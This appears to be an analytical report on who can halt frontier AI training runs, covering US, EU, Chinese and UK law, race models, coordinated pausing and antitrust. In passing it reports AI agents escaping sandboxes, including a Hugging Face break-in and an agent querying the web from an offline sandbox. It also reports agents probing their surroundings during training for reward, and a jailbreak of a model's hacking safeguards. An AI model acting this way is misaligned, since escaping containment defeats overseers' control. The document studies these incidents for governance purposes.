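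The law does affect halting indirectly, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If the developer promises there to stop training at a certain threshold, the state can fine it for breaking that promise. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A developer that fears a fine therefore has some incentive to promise less.

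In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and stop training them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing, though not from training, a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the bill.

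### Federal review before release

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. The bills that would let federal officials block or halt these models are still proposals, *The strongest AI bills yet* reported on December 4 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Until one passes, federal policy rests on executive action.

The main policy is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for this decision while still developing a model. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and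 can choose those partners with officials.

The review is voluntary and narrow. It tests for hacking, so a model that could help make a biological weapon, or that had learned to evade its developer's oversight, would not necessarily qualify for it. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Because that list includes development, officials cannot use the order to require a permit for training.

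The order left agencies' other legal powers intact, however, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

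At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use two of the company's models anywhere in the world. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow flaw would essentially end new releases if the same standard applied to every company.

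*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what led to this. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the flaw made a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic said the flaw exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

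Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously do freely. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that this order was unusually broad.

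The letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it found no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner.

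A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export control bureau advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

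Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best reply, which is that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology. A foreign company could send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay questions this argument because the rules on releasing code to foreigners inside the United States exclude machine-readable code, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the original from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He calls its authority plausible on its face and suggests that dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That theory would more easily justify controlling certain answers than banning all foreign use.

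No court ruled on whether the controls were legal before they ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the ordinary procedures for challenging federal agencies, so a company has to argue that officials had no such power at all or that they violated the Constitution, and cannot win simply by showing that they misjudged the danger.

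On June 26, Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

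Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. It adds that government researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a strong incentive to make the order look unnecessary, but if its account is accurate, officials took a model away from the public for 18 days over something that weaker models could also do.

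The decision process does not inspire much confidence either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he attributed that assessment to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Asked what would make the next company cooperate voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

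That threat seems to have made the voluntary review harder to refuse. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. A company can still decline such a request, but it now has to consider that an order might follow.

None of this stopped Anthropic from training. The letter restricted who could receive or use two finished models, but American employees could keep working on their successors. Commerce could come closer to halting a run by requiring a license for foreigners to handle an unfinished model's weights. Weights fit export law better than remote access does, because they are the technology itself. Such an order would take foreign researchers off the run, which might stall at a company with many of them. Rozenshtein warns, however, that it could also exclude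 the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government.

An order like the one in June would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later, because the agents involved were working for OpenAI, not for foreign customers.

### Could emergency powers support a halt?

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct private companies for national defense. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and protecting critical infrastructure. Two of the three parts of the Act still in use are relevant to AI training.

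Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that made developers report on their training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. A reporting requirement doesn't give officials the power to halt a run, but they need to know that a run exists before they can stop it.

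Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate scarce materials and services. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways the government could use these powers to control training. It could allocate AI chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or it could order companies that failed to meet them to prioritize work other than dangerous frontier models, which would in effect halt the training of those models.

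The paper calls this "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used the Act to speed up production of masks and ventilators, the kind of use Congress designed it for. Critics of Biden's order argued that the Act is about production and cannot support restrictions. Bullock and colleagues reject that argument for safety reporting, since testing is part of making a product, but a court might find it more persuasive against an order to stop making the product.

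In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to give the military wider use of Claude than Anthropic would allow. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), said that the government had never used the law to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. A president who can redirect a developer's work could also order a risky project to continue. According to Lawfare, the Act's latest extension ends in September 2026, so any new order after that would depend on Congress renewing it.

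The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions, is a worse fit. The president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and can then block transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals. An American company training a model in Texas for its own use may not be making any such transaction. The law also exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to the Harvard essay, it is an even weaker legal basis for the June order than export controls. It would be more useful against a foreign company renting American chips, or for making American developers pass safety tests before selling abroad.

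An older law, Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, comes closer to letting the government halt a training run. It lets the president seize or shut down electronic devices in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues think "devices" could possibly include servers, but they consider it unlikely that anyone will use the power. They conclude that existing powers cannot be combined into a proper system for licensing the training of frontier models, and that Congress would have to create one.

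A president facing an obvious catastrophe would probably not wait for that. Engineers at a frontier developer would likely obey a direct order first and leave the legal arguments for later, as Anthropic did in June. The legal weakness matters more in likelier cases, where the evidence is ambiguous and the company thinks the government is wrong.

### China and Britain

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so on paper they cover release but not most training. In practice, Chinese officials have more leverage than the rules suggest. In November 2020,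 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to begin. A Chinese developer would probably comply with a request to stop a training run even if the regulations did not mention it.

Britain has no frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot block a release or a training run. But ministers have a general power that could cover training. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations, including bans on specified activities, if an event threatens serious damage in the UK and existing law is not enough to deal with it. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. It would apply only to computers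 in Britain, so a developer based in London could still train its models abroad.

The table compares the main powers. The entries on speed are estimates except for the export controls, which Commerce has used.

| Power | Trigger | What it can stop | Speed | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties, or serious concern after an evaluation | Sale in the EU; its reach over training is disputed | Weeks to months | EU courts |
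| California's SB 53 | Failure to publish, report or follow the company's own framework | Nothing directly; the state can seek fines | After the violation | State courts |
| June 2026 executive order | Developer volunteers a model with strong hacking abilities | Nothing; the developer may delay release | Up to 30 days of review | None needed, because the developer can decline |
| US export controls | Officials see a national security risk | Foreign access to a model or its weights | Hours | Courts, on narrow grounds |
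| Defense Production Act, Title I | National defense need | In theory, training, by redirecting chips or work | Days, if the company obeys | Courts; nobody has tested this use |
| US emergency economic powers | Declared emergency, largely from abroad | Transactions with foreigners | Days | Courts |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Unlawful public service | The service; informally, probably training too | Hours to days | Formal review, of doubtful use against a political decision |
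| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Threat of serious damage that other laws cannot handle | Any specified activity in the UK, including training | Hours to days | Courts, and a vote in Parliament within seven days |

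## Can one developer stop while its rivals continue?

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training on their own in 2026, but only for weeks. Competition makes a longer halt much harder. A company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and influence while its rivals keep building the same dangerous technology. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the AI company employees who petitioned the US government in July described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If they are right, a developer may see the danger, want to stop, and still continue. Then at least part of the responsibility would need to lie with someone who can stop every developer at once.

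### Why two careful companies might both continue

Suppose two companies, Heron and Plover, are each training a risky model and can halt or continue. They compete for a market worth 100 points. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one continues, it gets 80 points and the other gets 20. Each run that continues also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each company would lose 100 points, so it lowers each company's expected total by 10 points. The numbers are invented.

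| | Plover halts | Plover continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron halts** | Heron 50, Plover 50 | Heron 10, Plover 70 |
| **Heron continues** | Heron 70, Plover 10 | Heron 30, Plover 30 |

Both companies would rather halt together, for 50 points each, than continue together, for 30 each. But whatever Plover does, Heron is 20 points better off continuing, because it gains 30 points of the market and loses 10 to the added risk. Plover faces the same choice, so both continue, even if neither is reckless or misinformed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

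With other numbers, halting alone makes sense. If Heron's lead is so large that it would lose only 5 points of the market by halting, it should stop, since it avoids 10 points of risk. It should also stop if it privately believes that its run adds 40 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The break-even point is as high as 30 because Heron counts only its own losses. If it also counted the harm to everyone else, a much smaller added chance of disaster would be enough to justify stopping.

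Heron might also expect Plover to follow its example. If Plover is certain to copy whatever Heron does, Heron gets 50 points by halting and 30 by continuing, so it should halt. If Plover will continue if Heron continues but might halt if Heron halts, Heron should halt when it thinks the chance of Plover following is above one half.

The table assumes that halting removes Heron's share of the danger. If Plover would train an equally dangerous model a few months later anyway, a halt might remove much less of it, and Heron would have even less reason to stop.

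### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), rather than choosing only whether to halt or continue. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

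The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Cutting precautions slightly makes a team more likely to win but also makes its victory more dangerous. In the model's equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. Once there are enough teams to push the level below 1, doubling the number of teams halves each team's safety level.

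Knowledge changes the incentives. Teams that know only their own ability take more risks if they are weak, because they need the extra speed. If everyone's ability is public, the leader cuts precautions when the runner-up is close behind. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
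| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. This is because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

Real developers are probably closest to the bottom row, since they can all try each other's released models. This is a reason for caution about transparency, because telling rivals how capable a new model is could make them hurry. But the race model leaves out information about rivals' precautions, which might reduce the pressure to hurry by showing each company that the others have slowed down too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust, merging teams or agreeing on common aims could reduce the danger.

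The model shows the direction of these effects better than it estimates real risks. It assumes a single race with a single winner, and that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that an unreleased research model can do damage too. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger it adds by cutting precautions. Companies disagree about this, and the one that most underestimates the danger has the least reason to slow down.

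### What a lone halt can achieve

Competition does not always prevent a developer from stopping alone. The halts of 2026 are consistent with the view that competition discourages companies from stopping, but that they will still do so when it requires little sacrifice or the danger is hard to ignore. No frontier developer has yet tested what happens in a long halt.

A company that halts alone can delay the most advanced models only by about the length of its lead. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, the delay lasts three months, until a rival overtakes it. If the company in second place stops, there is no delay at all. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so even the leader could delay the most advanced models only by months. But any company that halts still removes the danger of its own run, which is reason enough to stop if its agents are breaking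 out of their test environments.

Anthropic has gone further, arguing that stopping alone could do harm. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay by the company's research institute, which warned that a slowdown could put everyone in more danger if it let the least careful developers catch up. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in February when it dropped its promise to pause.

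This could be true, but only if the company that stops is more careful than the ones that overtake it. Felstead points out that each developer may believe it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should keep going. They cannot all be right, and a company with billions of dollars at stake is a poor judge of its own carefulness.

Competition can also lead a company to hide a danger. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which concealed the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing already had a government regulator, however, so the case is better evidence that competition can harm safety than that governments can prevent the harm.

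One reply to the competition argument is that a halt can change what rivals do because the company gives up revenue. That makes it more believable than a company that only issues a warning, which anyone can do for free and which is easy to dismiss if the company would benefit from new rules. The halt might persuade rivals that the danger is greater than they thought, or embarrass them into stopping. In the table, either effect would help if it made Plover more than 50% likely to follow.

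So far, accidents seem to have been more persuasive than halts. Amodei wrote in his September essay that the growing use of AI to build AI and the Hugging Face break-in convinced him to call for a slower pace. He did not list OpenAI's decision to pause after the break-in as a reason.

### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can also make companies safer. He calls this a "race to the top", in which one developer adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to keep up. In his November essay, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

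There is some evidence that rivals copy a developer's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed Anthropic in adopting if-then commitments. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. But these practices cost far less than stopping a large training run, and a company may copy them without also being willing to stop.

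Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. This is a problem for anyone who wants halts to spread by example, because a company that loses its lead by halting also loses some of its influence over the others.

Some former employees think the race is going the wrong way. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* quotes him accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Amodei's argument relies on talented people rewarding responsible companies. These two left the company he runs, although two resignations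 do not refute his argument.

### A plan for pausing together

If stopping alone achieves little, companies could agree to stop together. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out the most detailed plan for this. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, along with similar models. The developer also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
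3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, and works out why it failed and how to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett's proposed pause differs from the one in the 2023 open letter because a test result triggers it and there is a condition for ending it. In an earlier survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Deciding what counts as sufficiently dangerous is the hard part, and Alaga and Schuett leave it open. They also don't define which models are "similar", and rivals might have to reveal trade secrets to find out whether theirs are.

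The plan comes in four versions, which differ in who makes companies keep their word.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Who decides to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The other developers | Developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
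| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest option to start, but it leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place unless public pressure is strong. Under a pausing agreement, developers that broke their promise would pay a fine. In the example of Heron and Plover, any fine above 20 points would make halting the better choice for both. But if a new model proved to be worth much more than expected, a company might break its promise and pay the fine.

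Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept. One auditor applies the same tests to every developer, so none can choose easy ones, and it can warn rivals without their having to talk to each other. But companies might not trust one organization with the power to cost them billions of dollars. In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want a law to require pausing, because only that version gives a democratically accountable body a role in the decision.

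A leading company could abuse any of these arrangements by reporting a false danger to hold back its rivals. Under a variation with several auditors, a company that had fallen behind could do the same to catch up. Open testing and protection for whistleblowers would make this harder. Developers might also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then advance suddenly when it ended. Anthropic's six-week delay has the same weakness.

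### What happened after rivals agreed in public

In September 2026, the heads of rival companies publicly supported slowing down together. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), replied "Dario is right".

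Business Standard reports that Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward". In July he had proposed an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Musk suggested that companies give rivals early access to their models so the rivals could check them for security risks. Both ideas would help detect danger, but as reported, neither gives anyone the power to halt a training run.

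The executives also disagreed about what they could do without the government. Amodei wanted officials to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption or new laws. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

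OpenAI's second halt, later that month, followed another accident. During training in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access, an OpenAI agent found a gap and sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that a reviewer acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as planned, and stopping it by hand took more than two hours.

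OpenAI decided never to resume training that model. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in had proved insufficient. According to Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet*, OpenAI later resumed training but blocked frontier models from accessing the internet until it had stronger safeguards.

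Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety". This should reduce one source of pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and, eleven weeks after the essay, announced its training delay. All four companies signed the White House Accord, but Mascellino's account of its terms includes no limit on pace. After the September statements, monitoring improved and individual companies showed some restraint, but there was no joint halt or common limit on pace.

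### Why a joint halt might be illegal

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. They argued that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the executives' public statements amounted to an agreement, which could be difficult because the statements set no common limit. But companies considering a real agreement now know they can expect lawsuits.

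American antitrust law is especially strict about agreements among competitors to produce less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements, including those that simply fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons behind them. Felstead argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

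Safety may not be a valid defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering association that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people outside the market. But a company's lawyers must also consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of up to three times the plaintiffs' losses.

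The legal risk varies among Alaga and Schuett's four versions of a pause. Voluntary pausing raises little concern as long as each company decides independently. A pausing agreement carries the most legal risk. A mutual auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. Felstead notes that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, also help prove an illegal agreement.

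Other kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts an agreement to slow down with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. In 2014, federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Altman may therefore be right that companies can discuss safety without a waiver, and Amodei may also be right that they might need one to agree on a limit to the pace of development.

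### Exemption, guidance or mandate

Congress could exempt joint pauses from antitrust law. AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The reaction was largely hostile. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion.

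*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust waiver a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Their suspicion is reasonable because a group of leading companies could use a pause to protect its position. A narrow exemption could cover only pauses that an independent auditor triggers and ends. But it would only permit companies to stop together, and any company could still refuse.

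Antitrust agencies could instead publish guidance on which arrangements they would accept. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed an exemption but saw some value in guidance. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting.

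Guidance is quicker than legislation and easier to change, but it gives weaker protection. As Felstead points out, state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy, and private plaintiffs can still sue. A favorable letter might be enough for companies to share test results, but perhaps not to give up months of training.

A legal mandate would solve more of the problem. If a law required every developer to stop when a model crossed a stated threshold, companies that stopped together would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. It would also bind companies that would never sign an agreement. In the example of Heron and Plover, each is afraid to halt because the other could continue, and the law would remove that option. Felstead considers a mandate the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Legislators would have to decide what triggers a halt, what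 ends it and who settles disputes, all of which companies currently decide for themselves.

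## Who can tell that a training run has become dangerous?

A law requiring every developer to stop at the same threshold would work only if somebody noticed that a run had crossed it. Usually only the developer's own staff can tell. Officials learn later, and for some dangers no rule requires anyone to tell them. But the staff may still use poor judgment. In 2026, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and let the work continue.

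### What could justify a halt

Some evidence is available before a run starts, because developers first train small models and extrapolate from them to predict how the large one will perform. A common measure is perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to help pace progress. A worrying forecast could justify cancelling a run before it starts, when stopping is cheapest. But perplexity reflects general skill, and nobody can use it to predict whether a model will be capable of a specific task such as hacking a bank.

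Trends in particular abilities are more informative, although they can change quickly. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. A forecast from that trend would have been much too low, because the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026 and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

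Testing a checkpoint gives more direct evidence. In the summer, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking, the level at which the company's framework requires a halt. The technology site tbreak reports that OpenAI cited this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for its two-week pause. This is the closest a capability threshold has come to triggering any known halt.

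A reassuring test result is harder to interpret, because the model might have done better with more time or different tools. Tests also go out of date. The UK institute spent five months building its hardest simulated company network, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute wrote, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders, but the institute called its findings a minimum estimate of the models' abilities.

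A model can also behave badly during training, for example by cheating on tasks or getting around restrictions. The evidence is in the run's logs, which the developer holds. OpenAI later reviewed the logs of a run that contributed to the model behind the break-in and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often as training went on. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, so a run can become more dangerous while its scores improve.

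Poor security could justify a halt even if the model behaves perfectly, because someone might steal the model. Regulators should therefore not have to rely on leaks to learn how secure a developer is. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. The Financial Times relied on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not verify the report.

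An incident is the hardest evidence to dispute, but it comes after the harm has begun. The victim may also notice it before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July. ITPro reports that a planned British law would require essential services, data centers and IT providers to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Officials could then learn about an escaped agent from its victim before they hear from its developer.

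The table gives legal deadlines where they exist. The other times are estimates.

| Evidence | Who sees it first | How soon a regulator might learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted capability | The developer's researchers, before the run | No general deadline; the EU requires notice within two weeks if the run will cross its compute threshold |
| Test on a checkpoint | The developer's testers | Weeks to months, often shortly before release |
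| Misaligned behavior | Monitoring software and the staff who answer its alerts | Perhaps never, unless it causes an incident |
| Weak security | The developer's security staff | Perhaps never |
| Incident | The developer or the victim | 24 hours to 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York from January 2027 |

A deadline for reporting an incident helps only after someone has recognized the incident. Companies sometimes tell officials quickly without being forced to. According to ČT24's Czech report *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic say they immediately informed the US government when their experts, testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some encryption. Reporting a reason to halt one's own training run takes more candor, because the encryption news was valuable to the government and did not obviously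 count against either company's next run.

### Counting operations or measuring abilities

The EU and California use compute thresholds because anyone with a few facts can check them. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the training run passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about six days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 58. The developer knows this before the run starts, and an inspector can check the developer's figures against the number of chips and the electricity they use.

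The total computation used in a training run is a weak indicator of its danger. As training methods improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same computation, so a fixed computation threshold lets through increasingly dangerous runs. It also catches large models that are mostly harmless.

OpenAI describes the research model that drove the July break-in as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sold to customers. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part but did much less damage. A rule based on computation would probably have treated the two models alike.

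The danger also depends on how a company runs the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the company added the instructions and supporting software from its commercial products, even though the training computation was the same.

A capability threshold is closer to what people fear. But someone has to define the ability, build a test for it, elicit the model's best performance, and decide whether a near miss counts. A test can also detect the ability only after the model has it, and by then the developer may already hold weights that it would have been safer not to create.

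A law could use the amount of computation to decide which runs need close examination, and the model's abilities and behavior to decide which ones must stop. That would spare small developers most of the testing. It would still miss a dangerous model trained with too little computation to reach the threshold.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers carry out 200 large training runs, of which 10 are dangerous enough to stop and 190 are safe. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would raise 27 alarms, 8 for dangerous runs and 19 for safe ones. About 70% of the alarms would be false, even though the test classifies about 90% of runs correctly, and two dangerous runs would continue undetected.

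A high share of the alarms are false because safe runs are so much more common than dangerous ones. If only 2 of the 200 runs were dangerous, about 93% of the alarms would be false. Engineers who had investigated a dozen false alarms might reasonably doubt the next one.

Whoever runs the test can make it stricter or more lenient. Suppose a developer loses 1 point for each needless halt. For each dangerous run that continues, its developer loses 5 points, and everyone together, including the developer, loses 100.

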